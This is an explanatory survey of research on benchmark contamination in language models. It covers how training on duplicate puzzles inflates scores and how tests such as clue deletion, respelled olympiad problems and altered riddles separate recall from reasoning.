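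A paraphrased puzzle needs the same deductions as the original, so if training on exact copies had made the model better at logic, training on paraphrases should also have helped it with unseen puzzles. Some of the 6.5-point gain therefore probably came from familiarity with the test's exact format. The result also suggests that rewording a puzzle can sometimes keep a small model from benefiting from earlier training on it, but it would be risky to assume the same of a much stronger model.

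The results on MuSR were very different. Its murder mysteries are long stories that a language model wrote from a computer-generated tree of facts, and the solver has to choose between two suspects. The search had found no duplicates of them in Olmo 3's data, so the model had not already trained on the unseen half. Training on exact duplicates raised accuracy from 66.0% to 87.9% on the seen stories and 87.3% on the unseen ones. Training on new stories written from the same fact trees raised it to 85.8% and 86.2%. Because accuracy was nearly equal on both halves, the model had learned to solve MuSR mysteries in general and gained almost nothing from remembering particular culprits.

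Some of this may come from Olmo 3 imitating a better solver. Claude Opus 4.5 itself scores 91.6% on these stories. When the worked solutions came from GPT-4.1 mini, which scores 84.0%, Olmo 3 reached only about 82%.

Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern "shallow generalization", meaning that a gain extends to other items from the same benchmark but not to the wider ability. To test for the wider ability, they gave Olmo 3 a second benchmark as a control. The control for MuSR was True Detective, another set of mysteries, and the score stayed between 28% and 30% after training on any kind of MuSR duplicate. But the model was close to guessing on True Detective before this training, so a moderate improvement might not have shown up. The control for ZebraLogic was the ARC Challenge, which consists of school science questions, so its scores are weak evidence of skill at logic grids.

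The control for MBPP was HumanEval, another set of programming tasks that the model could partly do. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP raised the model's HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%. HumanEval was the most suitable of the three controls, so this improvement beyond MBPP weakens the case that the gains were shallow. Spiesberger and colleagues themselves treat flat scores on the controls as weak evidence.

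### A more realistic amount of exposure

Few leaks would expose a model to half of a benchmark with worked solutions, so Spiesberger and colleagues used MBPP to estimate how often duplicates occur naturally in training data. About 40% of the 0.1% of texts most similar to a test item were true duplicates, which is 4 in every 10,000 training examples for each item. They then fine-tuned three models on 10,000 ordinary examples, and again with 500 of these replaced by duplicates of MuSR stories, four for each of 125 seen stories. The table shows accuracy (%) after ten passes through the data.

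| Model | Stories | Ordinary data only | With semantic duplicates | With exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Seen | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Unseen | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | Seen | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | Unseen | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Seen | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Unseen | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Training on semantic duplicates raised accuracy on unseen stories by 10 to 11 points in all three models. After training on exact duplicates, the two Qwen models scored 34 and 25 points higher on seen stories than on unseen ones. After training on semantic duplicates, the gap was only 3 to 7 points, because both scores rose, as they do with practice.

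The amount of exposure may still be unrealistically high. The rate comes from beginners' programming tasks, such as computing the volume of a sphere, which appear in many tutorials, while the natural rate for MuSR was zero. The models also went through the data ten times, whereas *Olmo 3* reports two passes for supervised fine-tuning. After five passes, semantic duplicates had not helped Olmo 3 on unseen stories (56.5%, against 57.4% with ordinary data), and part of the advantage they showed later came from the ordinary run getting worse. The duplicates had helped the Qwen models after five passes, by 5 and 13 points.

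### Knights and knaves

Earlier experiments had found that a model can memorise its training puzzles while also getting better at new ones. In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) used knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which each character either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver works out which from their statements. The models, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, are now old, but the design is still useful. A program wrote and solved the puzzles, so the researchers could change one statement, or part of one, and compute the new answer.

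They used these small changes to define a memorisation score:

memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − consistency)

Consistency is the share of correctly solved puzzles that the model still solves after the change. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 45 of those 90 after the change, its score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.45. Multiplying by accuracy ensures that a model that solves no puzzles does not count as memorising.

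A model that has memorised nothing can still score above zero, because an unreliable reasoner also fails some of the changed puzzles. Suppose such a model solves each puzzle, original or changed, with probability r. The chance that it gets the original right and the changed version wrong is r(1 − r), at most 0.25. After fine-tuning on puzzles with eight characters, the scores on the training puzzles were around 0.5. If the changed puzzles were no harder than the originals, as the researchers had tried to ensure, unreliable reasoning cannot explain a score that high.

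Changes to the logic hurt the models more than changes to names or to the order of the statements. They could handle a familiar puzzle in a new wording, but often failed when the answer was different. (Accuracy fell almost to zero when knights became the liars, a problem that also arises with altered riddles.)

Yet the same models also improved on puzzles they had not been trained on. Training on puzzles with one number of characters generally improved accuracy on puzzles with other numbers. This is a more informative control than True Detective because the rules stay the same while the difficulty changes. In the largest run, GPT-4o mini was trained on 10,000 eight-character puzzles with answers but no working, and its accuracy on new eight-character puzzles rose from near zero to 52%. The researchers estimate that there are about 10²⁴ different eight-character puzzles, so recall of exact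 duplicates can hardly explain the improvement.

Xie and colleagues also trained models on wrong answers, which they made by switching the role of at least one randomly chosen character in each puzzle. Llama 3 8B improved on new puzzles even when every training answer was wrong, perhaps because most of these answers were still right about some of the characters. GPT-4o mini did not improve in that case, but it did when at most half the answers were wrong.

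As training continued, Llama failed a smaller share of its solved puzzles after they were changed, but its memorisation score still rose because its accuracy was rising too. For example, a model that solves 40% of its training puzzles and fails 80% of those when they are changed scores 0.32 (0.40 × 0.80). If it later solves 95% and fails half of those, it scores 0.475 (0.95 × 0.50), although its correct answers have become more robust. A rising score therefore means that the model has memorised more puzzles, but it may also be reasoning better.

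### What carries over to closed models

The controlled runs show that training on duplicates can raise a score, because the researchers chose the duplicates and compared the result with a similar run without them. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports another such comparison. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks after training on 15,000 clean examples, and 53.3% after training on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of all six benchmarks. On one of the six, a set of competition problems called AMC 2023, it scored 77.5% in both cases. The six-benchmark average was higher still, at 61.2%, after training on 1.2 million clean examples.

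The size of the effect is harder to estimate in a closed model, because outsiders do not know how many duplicates its training data contains, how often each one appears or at what stage of training. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) shows that these details matter. It describes an experiment that inserted benchmark questions with their answers into a model's pre-training data between 4 and 144 times. The benefit grew with the number of repetitions, but the model could lose it during later training.

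*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reviews earlier experiments that trained models on test items. In one, on machine translation, leaked test items inflated the scores of an 8-billion-parameter model more than those of a 1-billion-parameter model. In another, long training on plenty of fresh data reduced or even reversed the effect of earlier contamination. The leading closed models are probably much larger, which could make contamination inflate their scores more, but they probably also train on much more data, which could reduce the effect.

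Spiesberger and colleagues expect closed training sets to contain more semantic duplicates than Olmo 3's, because they are bigger and because developers now generate rephrased text. That is plausible but unconfirmed. They also warn against treating Olmo 3 as unusually contaminated, since they could find its duplicates only because its developers had published its training data.

Outsiders also cannot reliably detect exposure from a model's behaviour. Braun cites tests on small models whose makers had deliberately put benchmark questions into the training data once or twice. Every detection method tested scored within a few points of chance at telling those questions from ones left out.

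## Puzzle websites and olympiad archives with public solutions

Outsiders can rarely find out what a model has trained on, so it is safest to assume that it has seen any puzzle on a public website. Researchers still take test puzzles from such sites, partly because commissioning new ones is expensive, as GSM1k showed even for school arithmetic. A hobby site may also hold thousands of puzzles written by and for people, often with answers, hints and users' difficulty ratings. Olympiad archives are smaller but better checked, since a committee reviews each problem and the contestants' results show how hard it was.

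The sites differ in how much of the solution they make public. Braingle, a site for brain teasers, gives an answer with each puzzle, and Puzzling Stack Exchange, which a later section covers, shows users' answers under the question. The UK Linguistics Olympiad publishes its past problems with solutions. Puzz.link, a site for grid puzzles, mostly has puzzles without solutions. For difficult Sudoku, experts explain every step aloud in hour-long videos.

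### Braingle and the argument from low scores

For *Creativity or Brute Force?*, Han, Xia and colleagues (2025) scraped puzzles from Braingle along with their answers, hints and ratings. They kept the 250 mathematical and 250 logic puzzles that users had rated hardest. Students from a university maths club then removed the ambiguous ones and wrote hints where the site had none, leaving 242 mathematical and 236 logic puzzles.

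OpenAI's o3 did best of the seven models, with 79.6% on the mathematical puzzles and 68.4% on the logic puzzles. On the 50 hardest of each kind, it scored 66% and 50%. The overall scores seem to include the puzzles that the students had removed, because they equal 199 and 171 puzzles out of 250 but don't match any whole number of puzzles out of 242 or 236.

Han and colleagues take the models' many wrong answers as a sign that the benchmark is not overly prone to contamination, but this is weak evidence. If recalled answers are always right, a model's score sets an upper limit on how many answers it recalled. But o3 got 79.6% of the mathematical puzzles right, so it could have recalled most of the answers. A low score doesn't rule out contamination either, since the smaller Olmo 3 model failed most of ZebraLogic even though about half of the test was in its training data.

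In the slides for their talk on *Creativity or Brute Force?*, the researchers add that the puzzles need little background knowledge and therefore test "reasoning rather than recall". That is fair if recall means remembering theorems and formulas, but a model could still memorize the answer to a puzzle that needs neither. The researchers also put their own copy of the puzzles, which Han and Dai (2025) released as *The Brainteaser dataset*, behind a form that asks for contact details. The form keeps crawlers from reading that copy, but they can still read the puzzles on Braingle.

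One of their experiments comes close to a memory test, although they designed it for another purpose. They had o3 rewrite 30 of the hardest mathematical puzzles in the terse style of a competition, corrected 6 rewrites that had left something out, and tested three models on both versions. All three did slightly better on the rewritten puzzles. A model that depended on Braingle's exact wording should have done worse, so this is some evidence against word-for-word recall. It provides little evidence about recall in general, since models easily recognise a reworded puzzle and 30 puzzles is a small sample.

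### What the study of strategies can still show

Han and colleagues were mainly interested in how models solve puzzles. They distinguished brute force, which means trying possibilities until one works, from creative solutions, which use an insight to avoid most of the search. They had o3 classify the solutions, including its own. With ordinary instructions, o3 classed 13.0% of its solutions to the mathematical puzzles as brute force. When the prompt warned that brute force would earn no credit, the share fell to 6.3%. DeepSeek-V3, an older model without extended reasoning, used brute force on about 40% of the puzzles, and the warning made little difference.

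The comparison between prompts is valid even if the models had seen the puzzles, because anything a model remembered was available under both prompts. The change in o3's behaviour must therefore come from the instruction or from chance. The study can't establish that o3 found the insights itself, because Braingle's solutions often contain them. For 9.5% of the puzzles, o3 used brute force where the published solution did not, so it didn't copy the published working, though it may have remembered the answer.

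It can be hard to tell whether a model worked out an answer or remembered it. In one puzzle, Sandy and Sue each have a whole number of dollars, at most a million. The clues imply that their amounts are in the ratio 5 to 7, and that moving the first digit of Sue's amount to the end gives Sandy's. o3 derived the ratio and then wrote that "a direct check" gives $384,615 for Sandy and $538,461 for Sue. Han and colleagues interpret this as trying every possible amount, but the reply contains no such check, and it would look the same if o3 had remembered the two numbers.

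When the prompt discouraged brute force, o3 wrote out a proper derivation. Let Sue's amount have n digits, with first digit d and the rest forming the number R. The ratio then gives:

65R = d(5 × 10ⁿ⁻¹ − 7)

With six digits this reduces to 5R = 38,461d, so d must be 5 and R must be 38,461. Anyone can check this working, which shows that o3 could produce a valid argument for the answer but not whether it had already learned the answer in training.

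o3 also had a habit of calling a result "well-known" or "classical" instead of proving it. To discourage this, the researchers told it that the puzzle was novel and had no outside literature, which was untrue of anything on Braingle. The false references became rarer. For a study of recall this instruction would be a mistake, because it changes what the model writes and not what it remembers, and a remark that a puzzle is a classic is sometimes correct.

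### Pencil Puzzle Bench and the etiquette of not posting solutions

Pencil puzzles are grid puzzles such as Sudoku, Nurikabe and Slitherlink, in which the solver shades cells, draws lines or writes numbers according to fixed rules. For *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, Waugh (2026) collected 62,231 of them in 94 varieties from puzz.link. A solving program confirmed that each had exactly one solution. The test uses 300 puzzles, 15 from each of 20 varieties.

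Waugh tested 51 models. When asked for the whole solution at once, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking solved 27.3% and GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning effort solved 27.0%. GPT-5.2 would probably have scored higher, but 35% of its requests failed before it could answer, apparently because they ran too long. Waugh also let models make moves one at a time while a program reported which rules they had broken. On the 84 puzzles that GPT-5.2 tried both ways, this feedback raised its score from 20.2% to 56.0%. The scores date from March 2026, and developers have released much stronger models since.

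The argument for low contamination is that the puzz.link community considers it bad manners to post solutions. That would put the puzzles at level 2 of the four levels of novelty, where the puzzle is public but the solution is not. *Pencil Puzzle Benchmark* (2026), the announcement from Waugh's company, Approximate Labs, makes the same argument. It is a better argument than can be made for Braingle, but it depends on a custom, and Waugh does not report searching for solutions to the 300 puzzles. Puzz.link also gathers puzzles from personal blogs and from competitions, which usually publish their solutions afterwards. A model could also be trained on solutions that nobody has posted, because the solving program Waugh used is public and a developer could run it on any puzzle from the site.

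The scores are stronger evidence than the etiquette that GPT-5.2 was not recalling published solutions. With reasoning switched off, it solved 1 puzzle in 300, so it can have had almost no solutions memorized well enough to repeat directly. Its score rose steadily with reasoning effort, as one would expect if it was working the puzzles out. Extended reasoning can also help a model recall memorized text, but a typical solution here has more than 50 moves, which is a lot to recall from a page that few people copied. A model that remembered the solution would also have gained little from a program that pointed out its mistakes.

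None of this protects the benchmark in future. The release includes step-by-step solutions to the full set of puzzles, which Waugh recommends for training, and the 300 test puzzles come from that set. Visitors to Approximate Labs' website can also replay the models' attempts move by move, including the successful ones. If a model's developers collected training data after 2 March 2026, solutions to the test puzzles were already public.

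### Sudoku-Bench and its spoken solutions

*Sudoku-Bench* (Seely, Imajuku and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 hand-made puzzles: 15 on a 4 × 4 grid, 15 on a 6 × 6 grid and 70 on the usual 9 × 9. Most are variants with extra rules, but 20 are ordinary, difficult Sudoku from the Japanese publisher Nikoli. The hosts of the YouTube channel Cracking the Cryptic selected another 50 for the benchmark. Seely and colleagues call memorisation "infeasible" because each variant combines its rules in a new way.

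Their main example is a puzzle called *Ascension*, whose grid starts empty. Some cells contain circles with arrows, and the digits along an arrow must add up to the digit in its circle. Cells a chess knight's move apart can't contain the same digit. These rules force the digits in five of the circles to increase from one to the next. The second of these five digits must be at least 6, because it is the sum of three different digits and 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, and at most 6, because three larger digits follow it. Both rules are common, but no other puzzle leads to this deduction, so a solver can't copy it from elsewhere.

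A solver can, however, copy the opening deduction from a solution to the same puzzle. An expert solved *Ascension* in a public video, finding the opening deduction after about four and a half minutes. Such videos reveal a solution unusually fully, because the hosts explain why each digit must go where it does. Seely and colleagues paired transcripts of the channel's videos with the solvers' moves and released the data for training models. A model trained on it could learn both the answer and the reasoning for any test puzzle it includes. New rules make it harder to transfer a solution from one puzzle to another, but they don't prevent a model from recalling the solution to a puzzle it was trained on.

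In May 2025, at least, the models gained little from any such memory. The best single-attempt score was 14%, from o3-mini. It solved 11 of the 4 × 4 puzzles, 1 of the 6 × 6 puzzles and 2 of the 70 full-sized ones, so it can have recalled at most 2 of the 70 full-sized solutions. This limit applies only to o3-mini, and interpreting a high score from a newer model would require checking which puzzles have public videos or transcripts.

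### Removing a clue that the answer needs

A tester can check directly for recall of a public puzzle by deleting a clue needed to solve it and giving the model the rest. If the model still gives the published answer, it did not derive that answer from the puzzle. It may have recalled the answer or guessed it, so the tester needs to know how often a guess would be right.

Suppose 50 puzzles each ask for a code, and removing one clue leaves ten codes that fit equally well. A guesser would hit the published code about 5 times. If a model hits it 30 times, then with s for its success rate and g for the success rate of guessing, the share of answers that it got from somewhere else is:

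(s − g) / (1 − g) = (0.6 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1) ≈ 56%

The test needs no second set of puzzles and so avoids the problem of matching difficulty. It can miss recall, though, because a model may notice the gap and decline to answer, or may need the full text to trigger its memory. (The next section covers a related test, in which a model completes a partly quoted riddle.)

For grid puzzles, the effect of deleting a clue could be determined exactly, because a solving program can list every solution that remains. Waugh used such a program to generate the complete puzzles' solutions and confirm that each puzzle had only one, but does not report a test with clues removed. Most published tests of this kind use language puzzles, for which it is harder to prove that the answer can no longer be derived.

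### LINGOLY-TOO and rewritten languages

A typical problem from the UK Linguistics Olympiad gives words or sentences in a language that few contestants know, with English translations. The contestant works out the rules from these examples and applies them to translate new sentences. School students can solve the problems without having studied linguistics, but a language model may already have learned the language in training.

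In *LINGOLY-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this advantage by changing the spelling of the language in 82 problems. They made up to six versions of each problem, giving 6,995 questions including the originals. Swapping letters at random would have ruined many of the problems. In Turkish, for instance, the ending that means "without" is *-siz* after e or i, *-suz* after o or u, *-süz* after ö or ü, and *-sız* after a or ı. The researchers could swap one pair of vowels for another, but splitting a pair would have destroyed the rule. They wrote such restrictions by hand for every problem.

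The best models scored about 59% on the original problems. The top score on the rewritten ones was 48%, from GPT-5, which solved 81% of the easiest level and 31% of the hardest. Remembered answers can't explain the whole drop, because it also appeared on problems from the 2025 olympiad that the organisers had not yet published. In a trial of 172 people on six of the easier problems, those given a rewritten version also scored 5.7% lower, probably because the words looked strange. The models' drop tended to be larger for languages with more written material, which suggests that knowledge of the language explains a good part of it.

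Khouja and colleagues also ran the removed-information test, asking the questions in both spellings without the examples needed to solve them. In early 2025, OpenAI's o1-preview got about 7% of these unsolvable questions right in the original spelling and below 1% in the rewritten one. The table gives the published percentages of exactly correct answers for two other models, both now old.

| Type of answer | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, rewritten | Llama 3.3 70B, original | Llama 3.3 70B, rewritten |
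|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 16 | 8 | 19 | 11 |
| Single character | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Yes or no | 62 | 31 | 19 | 49 |
| Other, mostly words and phrases | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| All | 8 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The "other" row is the most informative because a model can hardly guess a phrase in a language it doesn't know. The yes-or-no figures mean very little, since those questions make up only 0.6% of the total. The rewritten version shows how well a model can score by guessing, and GPT-4o's extra 6 points in the original spelling must come from something it learned in training.

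A model may also answer correctly because it knows the language, not because it remembers the published answer. In one case GPT-4o correctly produced *Aeth meddyg i Gymru*, Welsh for "A doctor went to Wales". A model that knows Welsh can write this without having seen the olympiad problem or reasoning from the puzzle. To separate knowledge of a language from memory of an answer, a tester could run the same deletion on unpublished problems in the same language, where only knowledge of the language would help.

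### The Question Damage Score

Removing all the useful examples makes a problem unsolvable, but also makes it look very different from the original. In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) removed a single example instead. They made two shortened versions of each of 53 UK Linguistics Olympiad puzzles from 2010 to 2025, which had an average of 16 examples each. One version left out an example chosen at random, and the other left out the example that the most questions depended on.

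They find that example by counting words. An example's Question Damage Score is the number of questions that need a word from it that appears in no other example. A question "needs" a word if it occurs in the question or its reference answer. In a puzzle on Pali, an ancient Indian language, only the third example contains *hoti*, meaning "is". Two questions need that word, so the example scores 2. In 46 of the 53 puzzles, at least one example scores above zero. The other 7 repeat enough information that, by this measure, deleting any one example does no harm.

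Majmudar and Filatova gave the original and shortened puzzles to three leading models and told them not to answer if information was missing. The models rarely declined, and they often answered correctly even without an example that was essential according to the score.

Majmudar and Filatova warn against treating this as proof of memorisation. The score treats every word as a separate item, while many languages build words from parts that also occur elsewhere. Suppose the only Turkish example with *evsiz* ("homeless") is deleted. A careful solver can still put the word together if the remaining examples include *ev* ("house"), *diş* ("tooth") and *dişsiz* ("toothless"). The score would count the question as unanswerable even though the solver had answered it by reasoning. The researchers therefore also had a language model judge which deletions were clearly destructive and which were borderline.

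The direction of translation matters too. Someone translating a Pali sentence into English who knows every word except *hoti* may well guess that the missing word is "is", but someone translating into Pali could not guess the letters h-o-t-i. Questions that ask for the foreign word are therefore better evidence, although a model trained on Pali texts would still be able to supply it. Making the same deletion in respelled puzzles would show how much of the success comes from inference and guessing alone.

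Artificial puzzles avoid some of this uncertainty. Majmudar and Filatova mention TreeCut, which generates arithmetic problems with a record of which facts depend on which, so a program can determine with certainty when a problem has become unsolvable. But recall is a real possibility only with public puzzles, since newly generated problems have no published answers. When the puzzles are about language, the tester can't know as exactly what is missing.

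### Old classics, faulty solutions and rival answers

The date of a post on a hobby site is a poor guide to the puzzle's age. The Braingle benchmark includes the famous puzzle about five houses in which the German owns the fish. It also includes a familiar job interview question about the best way to find the highest safe floor of a 100-storey building with two billiard balls. Another question is to find the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two ways. The expected answer, 1729, is known from an anecdote about the mathematicians Hardy and Ramanujan. Puzzles also spread between sites, and a blog called PuzzCulture gives advice on solving what appears to be the same ten-digit number puzzle as one in the benchmark. Removing Braingle from the training data would therefore not remove all the solutions.

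The solutions on such sites can also be faulty. One Braingle puzzle asks for an arrangement of the digits 1, 1, 3, 3, 7, 7, 9 and 9 that is prime both forwards and backwards. Each pair of neighbouring digits must also form a prime in both directions. The site's solution, as Han and colleagues reproduce it, narrows the search to a few candidates but leaves out 97973113 and its reverse. The final answer is still right because 97973113 is divisible by 7. When o3 had to split this solution into steps, it included the missing pair without comment.

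A wrong final answer would do more damage, because it would penalize a model that solved the puzzle correctly and reward one that remembered the site's mistake. Han and colleagues report that students inspected the puzzles once, but not that anyone re-solved every puzzle without seeing the answer. During the making of GSM1k, that check eliminated about a third of the problems. A known mistake can at least help detect memorization, since a model that repeats an odd wrong answer has probably seen it.

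Many puzzles have more than one valid answer. The smallest number that is the sum of two positive cubes in two ways is 1729. If cubes of negative numbers count, the smaller number 91 also qualifies, as 27 + 64 and as 216 − 125. Another Braingle puzzle asks for the number 5 from two 2s and any mathematical symbols. The site's answer is the square root of .2⁻², which is the square root of 25. o3 put the 2s side by side, took the square root of 22 and rounded up, which also gives 5 and breaks no stated rule. Han and colleagues nevertheless used o3's solution as an example of a flawed one for other models to correct. DeepSeek-V3 rejected it on the mistaken ground that 22 uses too many 2s, while a smaller model correctly accepted both answers.

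When a puzzle has several valid answers, comparing replies with a single published one favours recall over reasoning. Pencil Puzzle Bench also takes its puzzles from a hobby site, but it avoids this problem by using a program that checks completed grids against the rules rather than an answer key.

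## Famous puzzles altered so that the remembered answer is wrong

Instead of deleting a clue, a tester can change a famous puzzle so that it has a different answer. In an old riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days, and leaves on Friday. The solver has to explain how, and the answer is that Friday is his horse. If the riddle is changed so that he leaves on Monday, there is nothing to explain, because Monday is three days after Friday. A solver who still mentions the horse has probably remembered the riddle instead of reading it.

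An altered puzzle keeps almost the same wording as a famous one but has a different answer. A model that relies on recall is likely to give the famous answer, so the tester knows in advance which wrong answer to look for. On a completely new puzzle, such a model can only guess. The altered wording is meant to trigger recall, whereas the respelled linguistics olympiad problems were meant to prevent it while keeping the reasoning the same.

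### Thirty riddles with the trick removed

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that a literal reading gives the answer. One riddle asks what has keys but can't open locks (a piano). The altered version asks what has keys and can open locks, and a locksmith is a correct answer. Another riddle asks what to call a fly without wings (a walk). The altered version asks about a fly with wings, which is just a fly. In a third altered riddle, a cowboy arrives on Sunday and stays one night.

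The researchers gave all 60 items to nine models, ten times each, and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. Another model marked the replies, and a person checked 240 of them and mostly agreed with its marks. The researchers also had 100 adults at Princeton University answer six riddles each on paper, three of each kind, with no time limit.

The models solved 84.9% of the genuine riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones, while people solved 50.5% of the genuine riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones. In 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles, the answer relied on a trick that wasn't there. By contrast, 57.6% of people's errors on genuine riddles came from taking the question literally.

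The comparison with people is limited because Fascendini and colleagues left out eight answers from people who already knew the riddle, so the study can't show how someone who had memorised the originals would do on the altered versions. A person who has told the cowboy joke many times might also mention the horse. Still, people did adjust to the question, giving a non-literal answer to 63.3% of the genuine riddles but only 11.6% of the altered ones. The models did so for 82.7% and 49.7%.

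### Completing a riddle from its opening words

To find out which riddles the models remembered, the researchers gave them the first 40% of the words of each genuine riddle and asked them to continue it word for word. They had tried other lengths, but shorter openings often didn't identify the riddle, and longer ones left little except a stock ending such as "How is that possible?", which a model could guess. They scored each continuation from 0 to 1 for similarity to the real text and counted 0.8 or more as nearly word for word.

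| Model | Continued nearly word for word (%) | Genuine riddles solved (%) | Altered riddles solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 94.3 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30 | 78.0 | 39.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27 | 89.3 | 46.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 74.8 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 73.4 | 50.4 |
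| Qwen3.5 397B | 3 | 73.5 | 50.7 |

Models that continued more riddles also solved more of the genuine ones, with a rank correlation of 0.88. This correlation alone is weak evidence of recall, because a stronger model may be better at both tasks. Fascendini and colleagues found more convincing evidence by comparing how closely each model reproduced a riddle with its results on both versions of that riddle, allowing for differences between models and between riddles. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of solving the genuine riddle by 1.43 and the odds of solving the altered one by 0.76. A model with an even chance on each would therefore rise to 59% on the genuine riddle and fall to 43% on the altered one. Greater general ability should raise both figures, whereas memory of the old answer should raise the first and lower the second.

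The completion test can miss riddles that a model has memorized. Qwen3.5 produced close paraphrases of many riddles but continued only one of them nearly word for word. A model may also have memorized a riddle's answer without being able to reproduce the question.

The table also shows that a good score on altered riddles can have two causes. The three models that recited the fewest riddles solved 50% to 57% of the altered versions, more than any other model except Gemini 3.1 Pro. These three may have done well because they remembered fewer of the original answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro recited as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still solved 86% of the altered ones, so a model that remembers a riddle doesn't necessarily repeat its answer.

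*MedEinst* (2026) used a similar design in medicine, with cases altered so that the expected diagnosis no longer fits. It found no meaningful relation between a model's size and how well it avoided the expected diagnosis. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on the ordinary cases but gave the expected diagnosis on the altered ones more often than much less capable models did.

### Unpuzzles in familiar and unfamiliar settings

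A model may fail an altered puzzle because it remembers the original or because it can't solve the new version. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations by slightly editing 97 well-known puzzles to remove the difficulty. They call the results "unpuzzles".

In one of the originals, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? Each meeting changes the difference between any two of the numbers by either 0 or 3. For all the chameleons to become maroon, the numbers of purple and yellow must both reach zero, so their starting difference must be a multiple of 3. The same holds for the other colours. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, so the chameleons can't all end up the same colour.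 Malek and colleagues changed the 13 to 15, which makes the numbers of purple and yellow chameleons equal, so 15 meetings between them turn all the chameleons maroon.

All ten models tested on the full set did worse on the easy versions, called unpuzzles, than on the original puzzles. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 79.4% to 17.5%. OpenAI's o3, which did best on the unpuzzles, fell from 87.6% to 74.2%. In 22 of the 97 cases, OpenAI's o1 gave a wrong answer with a solution almost identical to that of the original puzzle.

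One of these was the Linda problem, in which a description of a woman suggests that she is a feminist. Many people wrongly judge that she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. In the unpuzzle, Linda is explicitly described as active in the feminist movement, and the question is whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in the movement. o1 wrongly chose the bank teller, explaining why two things together can't be more probable than one of them.

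A model can also give a correct answer while relying on reasoning from the original puzzle. On the chameleon puzzle, o1 answered "yes", but only because the old proof of impossibility no longer applied. The failure of that proof doesn't establish that the outcome is possible, and o1 never mentioned pairing off the purple and yellow chameleons.

For 64 of the unpuzzles, the researchers also wrote a version with the same logic in a new setting. In one, the chameleons became Spurs, Arsenal and Chelsea fans who switch to the third team whenever they meet a rival. If a model fails the chameleon version but solves the football one, it can do the reasoning, and the familiar wording probably misled it.

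The two scores give a rough estimate of how often this happens. Let s be the score in the new setting, a the score on the unpuzzles, and p the chance that familiar wording misleads the model on a puzzle it could otherwise solve. If the new setting is equally hard and triggers no memory, then:

a = (1 − p)s, so p = 1 − a/s

| Model | Original puzzle (%) | Unpuzzle (%) | New setting (%) | Estimated p (%) |
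|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67 | 53 | 70 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 | 17 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 | 15 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 | 8 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 | 6 |

All nine models in this part of the study did better in the new setting, by 5 to 19 percentage points, though for o3 the difference is only about three puzzles. Many of the errors remained. o1 got half of the unpuzzles wrong in their familiar wording and 41% wrong in the new setting. It may have recognised some of the original puzzles behind the new story, in which case the estimate of p is too low, or it may have been unable to solve the unpuzzles.

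The way Malek and colleagues selected the puzzles makes the gap look larger. They instructed puzzle writers to check that large models still gave the old solution or answer, and to try another edit if the models didn't. For the new settings they did the opposite, keeping a version only if the model that had rewritten it could solve it. The low scores on unpuzzles therefore show that such failures exist and are easy to find, but not how often a typical small change to a puzzle would cause one.

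### Misprints, and old answers that still fit

Someone who asks a chatbot what you call a fly with wings may have mistyped the riddle. A helpful chatbot might answer the riddle the person meant, and it would be unfair to mark that answer as a failure of reasoning. Fascendini and colleagues consider a related objection, that it is reasonable to expect a trick in anything worded like a riddle. They reply that the models still aren't checking whether the content calls for a trick. Their reply is fair for a model that misses the change, but not for one that detects it and treats it as a typing mistake.

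For *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) made 149 altered versions of 25 well-known puzzles and tested models on them. In one of the originals, three ants at the corners of a triangle each choose a direction at random and walk along the edges. They avoid a collision only if they all go the same way, which happens in 2 of the 8 possible combinations, so the chance of a collision is 3/4. In the altered version, the ants all "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the reference answer is 0. The GPT, Gemini and Claude models all answered 3/4. One explained that it took the phrase to mean "randomly pick a direction", which is a reasonable reading because the sentence makes little sense as written.

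A misprint is a less plausible explanation for the models' wrong answers to another puzzle. In the original, a condemned man must choose between a room of raging fires, a room of gunmen and a room of lions that haven't eaten in three years. The lions are the safest choice because they must be dead. In the altered version, they haven't eaten in three days. All three models still chose the lions. Their explanations used the new number, but falsely claimed that three days without food would leave the lions dead or too weak to be dangerous.

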